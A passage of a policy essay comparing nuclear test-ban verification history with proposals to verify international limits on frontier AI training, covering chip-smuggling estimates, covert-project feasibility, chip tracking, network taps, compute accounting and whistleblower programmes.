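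The administration instead wanted a more accurate way to measure yields at the 150 kt limit. It favoured CORRTEX, a method in which technicians lower an electrical cable into a hole beside the bomb. The shock wave crushes the cable as it spreads, and technicians calculate the yield from how fast the cable shortens. Foreign specialists had to work at the test site to use this method, which made it more intrusive than placing a seismometer a hundred kilometres away.

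The Soviet government agreed to the Joint Verification Experiment, in which Soviet specialists measured an American explosion in Nevada on 17 August 1988 and Americans measured a Soviet one at Semipalatinsk on 14 September. Each explosion had a planned yield of between 100 and 150 kt. The two governments also exchanged yields for some earlier tests, so seismologists could at last check their formulas against Soviet explosions of known size. The seismic estimates of the Soviet explosion's yield agreed closely with the on-site measurements. Seismologists could not use one explosion to calibrate their formulas for the whole Soviet Union, but most of the disputed explosions had occurred at Semipalatinsk.

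In June 1990 the two presidents signed new verification rules that allowed on-site measurement of the larger tests and inspection of some smaller ones. The Senate approved the threshold treaty that September, 98 to 0. Seismology had helped, but Soviet willingness to admit foreigners had changed much more since 1963 than the physics had. The treaty also let American weapons designers test at any yield up to 150 kt.

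### The Senate vote of 1999

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 banned explosions of any size, including those underground, which brought back the question the partial ban had avoided. By then, Burr and Montford write, monitors could detect tests above one kiloton in any environment with "high probability".

Opponents of the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty concentrated on smaller events. After a small seismic event near the Russian test site at Novaya Zemlya on 16 August 1997, some American officials suspected a nuclear test. Seismologists placed the event under the Kara Sea, some 130 kilometres from the site, and a panel that advised the CIA later concluded that it was not a nuclear explosion. Supporters of the treaty could point out that the network had detected an event of only about magnitude 3.5, though critics could answer that the American government had taken months to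 settle the matter. Shortly before the Senate voted, *The Washington Post* reported that the CIA could not monitor small Russian tests precisely enough to be sure of Russia's compliance.

On 13 October 1999 the Senate rejected the 1996 treaty by 51 votes to 48. Ratification needed a two-thirds majority, and only four Republicans voted in favor. Many opponents said that nobody could verify a ban on very small tests. They also doubted that the United States could keep its own warheads reliable for decades without testing them, a problem that monitoring could not solve. The science of detecting tests was far better than in 1963, but the task was also harder, because the 1960 draft had allowed explosions below magnitude 4.75 and the 1996 treaty allowed none.

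### Technical limits and political judgement

Nancy Gallagher, a political scientist, argued in *The Politics of Verification* (1999) that whether verification is adequate cannot be decided by science alone. People judge adequacy partly by how they see the rival, what they expect from arms control and how dangerous they think having no agreement would be. She therefore doubted that negotiators could settle such disputes by treating them as purely technical. Richards, a seismologist, and Zavales, a government official, likewise write that whether a monitoring capability is acceptable is "ultimately a political question".

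Much of the record supports her. Stennis wanted foolproof enforcement and Nitze accepted a serious chance of missing small tests, although both had the same detection technology available. Foster defended international supervision of posts whose data he considered unimportant. The strongest evidence comes from after 1963. By the late 1960s seismologists could monitor a comprehensive ban to the standard the United States had earlier demanded, yet governments did not conclude one for nearly three decades. If technical limits had been the main obstacle, agreement should have become easier as detection improved.

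Still, nobody in 1963 had a proven way to tell a small underground explosion from an earthquake at a great distance, so Kennedy could not have promised the Senate one. The physics is a better explanation than Gallagher's thesis for why the partial ban left out underground tests. The doubts raised in 1999 about very small explosions also had some technical basis.

The two explanations apply to different people. Someone like McCloy, who wanted to know whether the Soviet Union was cheating, could change his mind if the instruments improved. Teller and the Joint Chiefs had reasons to keep testing even if detection were perfect, and the Chiefs accepted the partial ban only after Kennedy promised to continue testing underground. Better detection could change the outcome when enough senators and officials were like McCloy and the treaty left the others most of what they wanted. Both conditions held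 in 1963. In 1999 the treaty would have ended all American tests, so its supporters could not offer the weapons laboratories the underground programme that had helped Kennedy win 80 votes.

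## The claim that a rival could train frontier AI in secret

No treaty limits the training of frontier AI, so the dispute is about how China would behave under rules that nobody has agreed to yet. In June 2026 Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models, described a pause in which leading laboratories in several countries would stop together if each could verify that the others had stopped. It admitted that verification would be hard. An article from the Council on Foreign Relations quotes the company as writing that training runs are "far easier to conceal than missile silos" and that "the incentive to defect quietly is enormous", because whoever carried on could inherit the lead.

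People who worry about secret training may be making any of three claims. China might sign an agreement and then cheat. China might already have powerful models or large computing facilities that outsiders do not know about. Or it might be impossible to check an agreement, whatever China intended. These claims need different evidence, and a person can believe one without the others.

### Who makes the claim

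Responding to Anthropic's proposal, the analyst Rob Enderle told SiliconANGLE (2026), a technology news site, that without ironclad verification, competing nations could ignore a pause and take the lead. Anthropic starts from nearly the same premise but treats it as a reason to develop verification.

American laboratories and policymakers also fear that slowing down alone would give the lead to China, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). A country that has promised nothing can overtake its rival openly, so this fear does not depend on cheating. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, explained the reasoning in a 2025 interview with ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology and policy. If the United States were two years ahead, it could perhaps spend six months of that lead making its own systems safe. If the two countries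 were level, the United States would have to worry about both unsafe Chinese systems and Chinese domination. This is an argument against slowing down alone, and it leaves open whether a mutual limit could work.

Michael Kuiken, a member of the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, thinks China has better AI than it shows. "I assume that their best is behind the curtain," he said in May 2025 at an event held by the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, adding that Americans should always assume this. According to The Washington Times (2025), he pointed to the sudden progress of the Chinese company DeepSeek earlier that year. His commission had already recommended a government programme modelled on the Manhattan Project to build AI that performs at least as well as humans at all mental tasks. Kuiken dismissed the fear that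 this would start an arms race because he thought one was already under way.

Enderle also holds that an agreement would be extremely hard to check. He said that tracking scattered computers, private data centres and research on algorithms around the world is far harder than monitoring something physical, such as a nuclear facility. Anthropic is concerned partly about time. It noted that earlier arms-control treaties took decades to build their inspection systems and the trust behind them, and it does not think there will be that much time with AI.

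### Estimates of smuggled chips

The best evidence that China has computing power outsiders cannot account for comes from smuggling. The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, but middlemen have smuggled in large numbers of them anyway. Most published estimates of how many come from three related models.

In the earliest of the three estimates, Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist of CNAS put the number of chips that reached China illegally in 2024 at between 10,000 and several hundred thousand, with a median of about 140,000 (CNAS 2025). ChinaTalk started from this figure to estimate 452,000 H100-equivalents by the end of 2025. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks the AI industry, gives the highest median in *Diversion and resale* (2026), 660,000 H100-equivalents over the same period, with a 90 percent range from 290,000 to 1.6 million. Epoch AI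 also borrowed part of the CNAS method, so the rough agreement between the three is weaker support than agreement between independent estimates would be.

Epoch AI estimated the number of diverted chips in two ways. It first added up the chips that prosecutors or journalists say went missing on their way through other countries, which came to about 282,000 H100-equivalents. It assumed that public reports capture between 10 and 80 percent of such diversion, most likely about 25 percent. After adjusting down for false allegations and chips that never arrived, it reached a median of 530,000. Nobody knows the true share, and raising the assumed share from 10 to 80 percent cuts the estimate by a factor of eight.

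Two cases account for nearly 90 percent of the 282,000. American prosecutors accuse employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion worth of Nvidia chips, though the indictment explicitly states only that servers worth $510 million reached China. In the other case, Megaspeed, a cloud provider in Singapore, imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors, but Nvidia found only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. The missing 50,000 may be in China, but the shortfall does not show where they went.

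For its other estimate, Epoch AI multiplied the number of Chinese dealers by their likely sales. Reporters for *The New York Times* found nearly 100 shops claiming to sell banned chips in 2024, and one dealer described orders of 200 to 300 chips at a time. This method gave a median of 700,000. Epoch AI then averaged the two results, which produces a narrower range than either had alone. The narrower range is justified only if the errors in the two estimates are independent. Some of the same cases appear in both, so the real uncertainty may be larger than the published range.

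Trade statistics provide a partial check on the smuggling estimates. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. The difference of more than $3 billion fits the estimates, although it may include some of the same chips as the criminal cases.

### China's total computing power

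Smuggled chips are only part of the compute China can use. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* counted every source and estimated the total at about 2.8 million H100-equivalents for the end of 2025. A colleague's separate estimate, based on the needs of Chinese AI companies, was nearly the same.

| Source of computing power | Central estimate (H100-equivalents) | 90 percent range |
|---|---|---|
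| Foreign chips bought legally | 460,000 | 395,000–570,000 |
| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 193,500–1,345,000 |
| Chinese-made chips | 904,000 | 560,000–1,100,000 |
| Chips rented in other countries | 1,026,000 | 600,000–1,800,000 |
| Total | 2.8 million | 1.8–4.8 million |

The low and high ends of the total's range are almost exactly the sums of the four low figures and the four high figures. The four estimates are unlikely to be all too low or all too high, so the total is probably known more precisely than the table suggests. Even 4.8 million H100-equivalents would be less than a quarter of the roughly 20 million that the leading chip designers had sold worldwide.

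Rented chips are the largest source but the least suitable for a secret project, because they are in foreign data centres, many of them in Southeast Asia, where the owners can see who their customers are and the host government can intervene. Excluding rented chips, there are about 1.8 million H100-equivalents inside China, or 9 percent of the world total. Epoch AI's customs data similarly show that about 10 percent of the AI computing power sold since 2022 went to China, including chips made there, while 72 percent went to the United States.

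Chinese-made chips raise a different problem because they never cross a border, so no foreign customs office records them. ChinaTalk considers its count of them fairly reliable because it comes largely from company reports, but the count would be less reliable if the Chinese government wanted to hide some of the output. There is little output to hide, however. Epoch AI expects Huawei, the largest Chinese producer, to make less than 4 percent as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026, and perhaps around 1 percent by 2028 if it cannot buy foreign memory chips.

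Chinese chips are also harder to use. In an earlier article on China's hardware, Epoch AI described their software as unstable and poorly documented. It concluded that Chinese developers could train on them at a higher cost but would prefer Western chips when they could get them. CNAS's *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025) found that only two of the Chinese models it counted were trained on Chinese chips.

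#### Civilian and military users

The same data centre can train a commercial chatbot one month and a military system the next, so counting its chips does not reveal what they are used for. An outsider who knows its size and location may still not know who is using it. This makes it easier for a government to run a secret project in a known facility, without needing smuggled chips. Chinese policy encourages the armed forces to draw on civilian technology, but American cloud companies also sell to the Pentagon, so shared use is not in itself a sign of bad faith.

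### From missing chips to a secret frontier model

Suppose that Epoch AI is right and 660,000 H100-equivalents reached China illegally. A covert project could do a lot with even a tenth of them. At 40 percent of their top speed of 10¹⁵ calculations a second, 66,000 H100-equivalents running for 100 days would perform

66,000 × 0.4 × 10¹⁵ × 8.64 × 10⁶ ≈ 2.3 × 10²⁶ calculations,

where the last factor on the left is the number of seconds in 100 days. That is about six times what it takes to train a model with 400 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens. Chips are therefore not the obstacle to a large secret training run. The case for a hidden frontier project still needs several more steps, and the evidence for them is much thinner.

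Chips that American officials cannot find are not necessarily hidden by the Chinese state. Selling them is legal inside China, and dealers advertise them openly. The known buyers look like ordinary businesses. One broker arranged a $120 million order of 2,400 H100s for a Chinese maker of electrical appliances. The order was so large that Nvidia required an inspection to check that the equipment was properly installed. This evidence is biased towards visible buyers, because a military programme would avoid buying where reporters could find it. Epoch AI thinks that most smuggled chips pass through dealers and brokers, but its range of estimates allows for more than 40 percent to take another route.

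The project would also have to bring the chips together and keep them away from paying customers. The known orders are mostly for tens, hundreds or a few thousand chips, which suggests that many owners each hold a small number. A government could buy or seize these chips, but companies that depended on them would notice. It could more easily take a large shipment at the border or factory, before anyone else had bought the chips.

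A hidden cluster would then have to be big enough to train frontier AI. Epoch AI estimates that all the smuggled chips at the end of 2025 had about as much computing power as xAI, one of the leading American laboratories. A project with a tenth of those chips would have been far behind. Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia, which is not secret, has about 7 percent of the capacity of the largest American one, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. If both used their chips equally well, a training run that took three months in Tennessee would take more than three and a half years in Horinger.

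A small hidden cluster is more valuable when an agreement strictly limits everyone else. Without a limit, a secret Chinese project has to outrun American companies that have several times as much computing power, whereas under a strict limit it only has to exceed what the others are allowed to do. Fears about cheating on a pause are therefore more plausible than the idea that China is secretly ahead today.

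Kuiken's assumption is weakest as a claim about the present. Americans had underestimated the Chinese company DeepSeek, but they found out because it published its model. Chinese laboratories, like American ones, want customers, investors and prestige, which they give up if they hide their best work. A government laboratory would have less reason to publish, so Kuiken could still be right. But he recommended making the assumption "at all times", so no finding could count against it. This may be a prudent rule for planning, but it is not evidence of how much China has hidden. Secrecy can also conceal weakness, as it did with Soviet missiles in 1961.

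### Ways a compute limit could lose its force

Even a rival with few chips might get around a limit on training compute if it needed fewer calculations, could spread them over many places, or could obtain the results from someone else.

How quickly better training methods weaken a fixed cap depends on how fast they improve. If the compute required for a given ability starts at C₀ and halves every T years, then after t years it is

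C = C₀ × 2^(−t/T).

Suppose an agreement forbids training runs above 10²⁶ calculations and a covert project can manage only 10²⁵. If the number of calculations needed to reach a given ability halves, for example, every year, the project can reach the ability the limit was meant to prevent after about 3.3 years. If it halves every eight months, the project needs about 2.2 years. Developers who obey the limit benefit from better methods too, and with ten times the covert project's compute, they would reach that ability legally and almost at once. The more immediate problem is therefore that the parties have to keep lowering the limit, and each reduction requires someone to monitor smaller clusters.

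A covert project might also spread its chips over several sites, though the chips' need to exchange data constantly makes this difficult. A model with 400 billion parameters, stored at two bytes each, takes up 800 gigabytes, and in ordinary training the chips must combine their changes to it at every step. Researchers have found methods that let separate sites work alone for longer before combining results. These methods would undermine a rule that applied only to very large data centres. They would do much less against a rule that counted chips, because splitting up a training run does not reduce the total computing required. Splitting usually wastes some computing, and it adds sites and people who know about the project.

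A state can also copy a model instead of training one from scratch. It might steal the parameters, which would give it the benefit of the whole training run for almost no compute. Gladstone AI, an American consultancy, reported in 2025 that the Chinese Communist Party had "almost certainly" penetrated all the leading American laboratories, though its evidence came from interviews rather than a documented theft. A developer can also train a weaker model on the answers of a stronger one, which is called distillation. In an essay on how the competition might look in 2028, Anthropic accuses Chinese companies of "distillation attacks" and wants the American government to stop them.

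Copying helps a country catch up, but only to the level others have already reached. If an agreement kept every party below a certain level, there would be nothing above that level to copy. The danger is greater when a state steals a model and trains it further, because a count of that state's compute would miss the earlier training. Better security at the laboratories would protect against this more directly than counting Chinese chips.

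Finally, developers now get a growing part of a model's ability from compute used after the main training run. They train it further on problems with checkable answers, or let it reason at length and try many solutions before it replies. A limit on the main run does not cover these gains, and measuring compute by calculation speed may understate how useful a chip is. Chinese companies legally bought about 1.5 million of Nvidia's H20 chips, which count as only about 224,000 H100-equivalents because they calculate slowly. But H20s have so much fast memory that, according to ChinaTalk, they are arguably better than H100s at running a finished model.

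Running models at length still takes a lot of hardware, and China is short of it. *The AI Diffusion Framework*, from CSIS, another Washington think tank, argues that China faces "stubborn compute bottlenecks" here even after DeepSeek's success. Both this objection and the one about separate sites are strongest against a treaty that caps single training runs or single buildings. They are weaker against a treaty that covers a country's whole supply of advanced chips, but the two governments would have to accept much greater and more intrusive access.

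In *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* (2026), Felix Choussat and Adam Khoja of the Center for AI Safety, an American research organisation, answer critics who believe a deal with China would need futuristic technology to make it cheat-proof. As a simpler solution, they propose that both countries give auditors comprehensive access to their major AI companies. The auditors could see new training methods, distillation and work done after training, which counting chips does not reveal. They could not see a government project outside those companies unless it took staff or chips from them.

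### Why China would have the same fear

China would have at least as much reason to suspect the United States. Most of the world's AI computing power is American, and American laboratories do not release everything they build. Fortune (2026) reported that by late July 2026 the Trump administration had spent two months restricting advanced models and releasing them selectively, with few published rules. It also reported that Anthropic had suspended its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models for several weeks to comply with export controls. A Chinese official who followed Kuiken's rule would assume that the best American systems were also secret. The official could also point out that Kuiken's commission had asked for a Manhattan Project.

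Shlomit Wagman, a fellow at the Harvard Kennedy School, argues in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI* (2026) that restraint is rational only if each side is confident enough that the other is also constrained, and that this does not require trust. For China to have that confidence, the United States would have to open its own laboratories and data centres to some form of checking, which American descriptions of the problem seldom mention.

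Chinese observers also doubt the motives behind American proposals. An analysis from a centre at Fudan University in Shanghai places Anthropic's suggested pause within a safety narrative that the company has been building for years. Enderle, who distrusts China, also called the proposal strategic marketing. Anthropic's own writing gives the suspicion some basis. In its essay on 2028, the company describes a good outcome as one in which America has defended its lead in computing power, and says the United States would then be most likely to engage China successfully on safety. Beijing could see a pause on those terms as an attempt to keep China behind. Peter Salib, writing for the legal site Lawfare, thinks China will refuse any deal that leaves it permanently in second place (*How to Make an AI Deal With China* (2026)). Better verification would not remove that objection, because it would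 be to the terms.

### The talks of autumn 2026

A mutual slowdown gained powerful supporters in the second half of 2026. In late July more than a thousand employees of leading AI companies asked the American government to support an international effort to develop the tools for one, and OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the request. On 12 September the four biggest laboratories publicly supported slower development, Berkowitz (2026) reported in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*. Sam Altman, OpenAI's head, wrote that "no amount of American competitive pressure should justify recklessness".

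*AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (Huamani and Chan, 2026) summarises Amodei's list of what governments might agree on, in order of difficulty. He thought a ban on a few obviously dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons, would be the most feasible. Shared testing of models before release would be harder, and a speed limit on AI systems that improve themselves harder still. He put a general slowdown or pause last. The possibility of secret training is a serious objection mainly to the speed limit and the general slowdown or pause, because they would require each government to know what the other was training.

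Later that month, seventeen Democratic senators asked President Trump to seek common testing rules with China and to consider a mutual pause (IANS, *US senators seek AI safety pact with China* (2026)). At his summit with President Xi Jinping in Washington, the two governments agreed to hold a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, which the White House calls "super intelligence", and to set up a channel for reporting incidents (*U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026)). They announced no limit on training and no means of verifying one. Trump said at the time that he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve the American lead.

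*US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reported that on 10 November Scott Bessent, the Treasury secretary, said he expected the dialogue to cover how to test advanced models before release and keep human judgement in command. A week later the governments had not explained who would staff the incident channel or which incidents they would have to report. China's public summary did not mention the work on testing that Bessent described. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) quotes Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, who thought cooperation might begin with limited exchanges of non-sensitive technical information but warned that distrust could delay even those.

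Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen later in November and agreed that humans should stay in charge of major military decisions involving AI. Udinmwen noted in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026) that neither side had explained how this would work.

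## How hidden AI training could be found

A government that wanted to break a limit on AI training could use chips that nobody else knew about, or chips it had declared for another purpose. Monitors would therefore have to find undeclared chips and data centres, and check that declared ones were not running forbidden training. The government could choose whichever method the monitors were less able to detect.

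Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, list four things that monitors would need to establish:

- the state has no hidden data centres
- its known data centres account for all the computing they do
- its developers describe their training runs truthfully
- the resulting models pass whatever tests the agreement requires.

Only the search for hidden data centres involves finding hardware, while the other three depend on access to known hardware. The paper covers only work that uses thousands of AI chips for several months, so that monitors could leave smaller users alone.

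### Counting chips from the factory

The search for hidden chips would start with bookkeeping:

missing chips = chips made − chips located − chips scrapped

The number of chips made is the easiest of these to establish. One Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes about 90 percent of the most advanced AI chips, according to the UN's *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025). *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) puts the number of relevant factories at fewer than 20. Monitors at those factories could record each chip as it left.

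Governments would declare where the chips were, and inspectors would visit the data centres, count the chips and install cameras to make sure none were removed. Scher and Thiergart think governments could start doing this immediately, because it needs access to the buildings but no new technology.

Chips sold before the counting began are harder to find. Epoch AI's median estimate of 660,000 smuggled H100-equivalents is about 3.3 percent of the roughly 20 million sold worldwide by the end of 2025. But the world's stock is growing fast, so chips already smuggled make up a shrinking share of it. If the stock reached 200 million, the same 660,000 would be only 0.33 percent, and the chips would be several years old. An agreement that started tracking new chips early would therefore leave a much smaller share of chips unaccounted for later.

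The growth of the stock also has a disadvantage for monitors. An error of 1 percent in the accounts would cover 200,000 H100-equivalents today and 2 million in a stock of 200 million, which could leave room for a large project.

Chips could also report their own location. A server sends a chip a message and times the reply. Since no signal travels faster than light, the chip can be no further away than

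d = ct/2,

where c is the speed of light and t is the time between message and reply. A chip that answers within a thousandth of a second must be within 150 kilometres of the server. Replies from several servers narrow down the position, and inspectors do not have to enter the building. The weak point is the secret key with which each chip signs its replies. If a government extracted the key, it could leave another device near the server to answer while the chip worked somewhere else. Scher and Thiergart think chips would probably need better protection against tampering before anyone could rely on this method.

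American officials already use a cruder form of tracking, hiding location trackers in some shipments of AI chips, according to OODA Loop's *US embeds trackers in AI chip shipments to catch diversions to China*. The trackers help build cases against smugglers, but officials use them only for selected shipments under investigation.

### Searching for hidden buildings

Scher and Thiergart argue for tracking chips rather than relying on a search for secret data centres, mainly because a government could split a training run between many small sites. A cluster of 5,000 H100s needs about 6 megawatts, roughly as much as 5,500 American homes. In 2023 researchers estimated that about 500 data centres worldwide had a capacity of more than 10 megawatts, so a site of this size would not stand out. AI chips may need unusual cooling equipment, but Scher and Thiergart think a determined state could disguise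 it.

A hundred such clusters would contain 500,000 H100s and use about 600 megawatts. They would be very hard to hide from satellites or from anyone studying the power grid if they were all in one place, but they might look like ordinary computing if they were spread over a hundred sites. Newer chips also use less power for the same work. If performance per watt keeps growing by a factor of about 1.6 a year, as it has recently, chips six years newer than the H100 could match all hundred clusters on about 36 megawatts.

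The second reason is that most data centres have nothing to do with AI. When Scher and Thiergart wrote, other kinds of computing used more than 80 percent of data centres' electricity. Inspectors who had to visit every medium-sized data centre would spend most of their time in places without AI chips, and some of those places would run classified government networks. The third reason is that any large country can put up a building, but few factories can make the chips, so monitors have few places to watch.

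Chip tracking would miss chips that a state diverted before the tracking began or made in a secret factory. A search for buildings might find those chips, so Scher and Thiergart recommend monitoring both chips and buildings. Baker and colleagues treat satellite images, financial audits and information from data-centre suppliers as useful supplements to their main methods, because each is easier to evade.

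### People who might reveal a secret project

A secret project would need engineers, electricians, guards and managers, and any of them might talk. Suppose that 1,000 people know about it and that each has a 1 in 10,000 chance of exposing it in a given year. If their decisions are independent, the chance that at least one of them does so within ten years is

1 − (1 − 0.0001)^(1,000 × 10) ≈ 63 percent.

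The figures are invented, and the result depends heavily on them. If 100 people know the secret, the chance falls to 10 percent. A state could also choose loyal staff, tell most of them very little and threaten their families. Still, the calculation shows why a ten-year project is much harder to hide than a six-month one.

Baker and colleagues propose programmes that would let employees report violations confidentially and reward them for it. They also suggest that monitors interview staff and check their accounts for inconsistencies. Both methods have precedents and need little preparation, but nobody knows how well they would work against a government that punished informers or coached its staff. Better lie detectors might help, though a government could also use them to persecute people.

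Intelligence agencies already look for secret projects through informants, intercepted messages and hacking, and they need no international agreement to do it. But other countries might not believe their findings, because an agency can rarely publish its evidence without exposing its sources.

### Checking what declared chips are doing

Monitors who know where the chips are still have to find out what the chips are calculating. In one approach, called compute accounting, each data centre logs every job it runs. Monitors add up the chip-hours in the log and compare the total with the number of chips multiplied by the hours in the period. If enough chip-hours are missing from the log, the operator could have used them for a secret training run.

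Small gaps in monitoring matter more when a country has many chips. If a country declared 20 million H100-equivalents and monitors could not account for 2.5 percent of their time, it could in principle do as much computing in that time as on 500,000 hidden H100s. The operator could also hide work by logging an eight-hour job as ten hours and using the other two for something else. To catch this, monitors would have to know how efficiently each job could have run. Baker and colleagues suggest using power meters and other sensors to measure how hard the chips were working, but they list the modelling needed to interpret the readings as an unsolved problem.

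#### Recomputing a sample

Monitors also need to know that the log is true. They could pick some of the jobs at random, run them again on hardware that they trust, and see whether the results match. They would not need to repeat much. If 1 percent of the entries are false, the chance of picking at least one false entry in a sample of s entries is

P = 1 − 0.99^s,

which passes 95 percent at about 300 entries, however long the log is. If only 0.1 percent are false, the sample has to be about ten times larger.

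A match shows that the declared program and data produced the declared result, but monitors would still have to examine or classify the program to tell whether it was permitted. A cheat might design code or data to pass the check while doing something else, and Baker and colleagues list tests for this as research still to be done. Repeating an AI calculation can also give slightly different results because of how the hardware orders and rounds its operations.

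The larger problem is that the logs contain trade secrets, users' private data and possibly military work, so the owner will not send them to a rival. But the monitors will not trust a check that runs on the owner's machines. Scher and Thiergart suggest a data centre that both sides trust to run the check without leaking anything, though they call this "a tall order".

#### Checks that keep the data private

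In *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, Cankaya describes a way to verify AI computing without hardware that both sides trust. He works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American research organisation. His design starts with network taps, simple devices that copy the data passing in and out of the AI servers. The tap calculates a hash for each piece of data, a short string of digits that can be used to identify it. The monitors receive only the signed hashes, and the owner stores the data.

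Later, the monitors choose some of the hashes at random. The owner must put the matching data into a sealed room inside the data centre, where computers repeat the calculation. If the owner has changed the data, the hash no longer matches. The room releases only an answer in a form both sides agreed beforehand, such as whether an approved model produced a given output. Each side would trust only chips from its own country, so the critical steps would run on separate, very simple devices whose results both sides could compare.

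A cheat would have to beat this system every time, because a single detected violation would expose the cheating. Missing hashes would reveal a disabled tap, so the cheat would have to make the tap produce convincing false hashes.

False alarms are a more awkward problem, because a mismatch could mean cheating, a software bug or a bit flipped by a cosmic ray. Cankaya expects the system to screen millions of jobs a day. If one honest job in 10,000 failed to match, every million checks would produce 100 false alarms. If monitors ignored mismatches, cheats could pass theirs off as errors, but treating each one as a violation would soon wreck the agreement. He therefore wants engineers to measure the normal error rate before the system is used, and the two governments to agree on how to investigate a mismatch.

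Zero-knowledge proofs, a mathematical technique, could eventually replace the sealed room. They let an owner prove that a calculation was done correctly without revealing the data. Cankaya treats them as a backup plan until they become practical for AI.

#### Limiting the network

Another approach would make declared chips bad at training, so that monitors would have less to check. An AI model answering questions takes in and sends out text, which is tiny compared with the updates that chips exchange during training. Scher and Thiergart suggest dividing a data centre into groups of, for example, 128 chips, with fast connections inside each group and very slow ones between groups.

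If the cables were limited to 10 megabytes a second, sending a full 800-gigabyte update to a model with 400 billion parameters would take about 22 hours, so ordinary training would almost stop. Inspectors could check the cables without seeing any code or data.

The same methods that let distant sites train together would weaken this limit. If a developer compressed the updates a hundredfold, each would take 13 minutes to send, and the groups could work alone for long periods between updates. Monitors could regularly wipe the chips' memory so that no group could build up progress in secret. In a first test by the engineering company Amodo Design, wiping a single rack of servers took about 24 hours and apparently left more than 100 terabytes untouched.

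### What is ready and what still has to be built

Baker and colleagues combine these methods into six layers, each of which could in principle verify an agreement by itself.

| Layer | How it works | Readiness | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security features in AI chips | Chips record and certify their own work | Some features on sale, but not secure enough against states | Owners may distrust the supplier or have to replace old chips |
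| Network taps | Separate devices copy the data between chips | Proposal, possibly using existing parts | Nobody has the full analysis method |
| Sensors | Power meters and similar devices check the log, along with recomputed samples | Meters exist, the full system is a proposal | Needs trusted computers and better models of normal use |
| Whistleblower programmes | Staff report violations | Could start soon | Depends on how many people know and how loyal they are |
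| Interviews | Monitors question staff | Could start soon | Staff may lie successfully |
| National intelligence | Agencies spy on one another | In use | Other countries may not accept the evidence |

Several layers together should be much harder to beat than one. If each had a 50 percent chance of catching a violation and they were independent, the six together would catch it 98 percent of the time, and the three that rely on people would catch it 88 percent of the time. But one government would be trying to defeat them all. If it can frighten its staff into silence, it weakens both the whistleblower programme and the interviews. The paper calls the layers "largely independent", which seems more accurate for the technical methods than for the ones that rely on people.

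They found a plausible answer to every practical problem they identified, but warned that a state could probably get around the technical layers until researchers had made substantial progress. In 2025 many of the devices did not yet exist, and nobody had tested any of them against a serious opponent.

Harack, Trager and colleagues are somewhat more optimistic in *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), published by the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative. They find that monitoring AI work in data centres appears possible within a few years if governments make a serious effort. In one version, engineers would install simple verification hardware in existing data centres and build a data centre, checked by both sides, for running private calculations. Harack and colleagues do not extend this finding to AI in mobile devices such as weapons, where they expect severe political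 obstacles to detailed rules.

These estimates all start from the day somebody pays for the work. In November 2024 Scher and Thiergart thought engineers could probably design and test a tamper-proof add-on processor in less than two years. It would sit beside an AI chip, record samples of the chip's memory and control which other chips it could exchange data with. In July 2026 the blogger Scott Alexander, who has recommended grants for verification research, still thought the necessary technology was one to two years away. Cankaya's design is a working draft, and he wants experts to find its faults on paper before anyone tries to break it in a laboratory.

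Until better devices exist, governments could make up for some of the missing technology by giving inspectors more access. Inspectors who can enter a data centre, count its chips and examine its cables do not need technology in the chips to prove where they are. Scher and Thiergart therefore think countries could verify many agreements even if they needed the agreements very soon. Each country would have to let foreign inspectors into some of its most sensitive buildings.

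### How much could stay hidden

The most detailed estimate of what monitors would miss comes from *AI 2040*, a scenario published in July 2026 by the AI Futures Project, an American non-profit. *AI 2040* is a recommendation rather than a forecast, and gives its plan only a 3 to 15 percent chance of happening. In the scenario, the United States and China agree in 2029 to slow AI development and open their data centres to each other's inspectors.

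*What Is AI 2040?* (Hamamoto, 2026), a guide to the scenario, describes how the two countries find existing chips. Companies that have bought more than 10,000 H100-equivalents declare them first. Within a year, monitors have accounted for the chips of every company that owns more than 0.001 percent of the world's AI computing power, or about 2,800 H100-equivalents. About 1 percent of sales cannot be traced, mostly because smugglers kept no records or owners had retired the chips. Satellite images lead to half of these chips, and the governments offer money and amnesty for the rest. This part of the scenario is intended to be realistic, but no government has tried it.

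People usually quote the figure that monitors could locate 98.5 percent of existing chips, which would leave 1.5 percent hidden. The figure comes from Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), Alexander's summary of a scenario he partly wrote. In a discussion of the plan, one of its authors described a much smaller covert project, with about 500,000 H100-equivalents, or 0.25 percent of the roughly 200 million worldwide at the start of 2029.

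The table puts these figures on a common scale by calculating each as a share of 200 million.

| Share of world total | H100-equivalents | What the figure describes |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5% | 3 million | Chips that monitors fail to locate, in Alexander's summary |
| 1% | 2 million | The most that each side thinks the other could be hiding after a year |
| 0.1–1.4% | 200,000–2.8 million | What China could divert without leaving clear evidence (80 percent range) |
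| 0.25% | 500,000 | The covert project in one branch of the scenario |

The 1.5 percent is therefore close to the top of the range of what China could divert, while the 0.25 percent is a particular project near the lower end. Some missing chips are broken and others belong to small owners with no connection to the government, so not all of them are in secret projects. A single project with the whole 1.5 percent would be six times as large as the one in the story.

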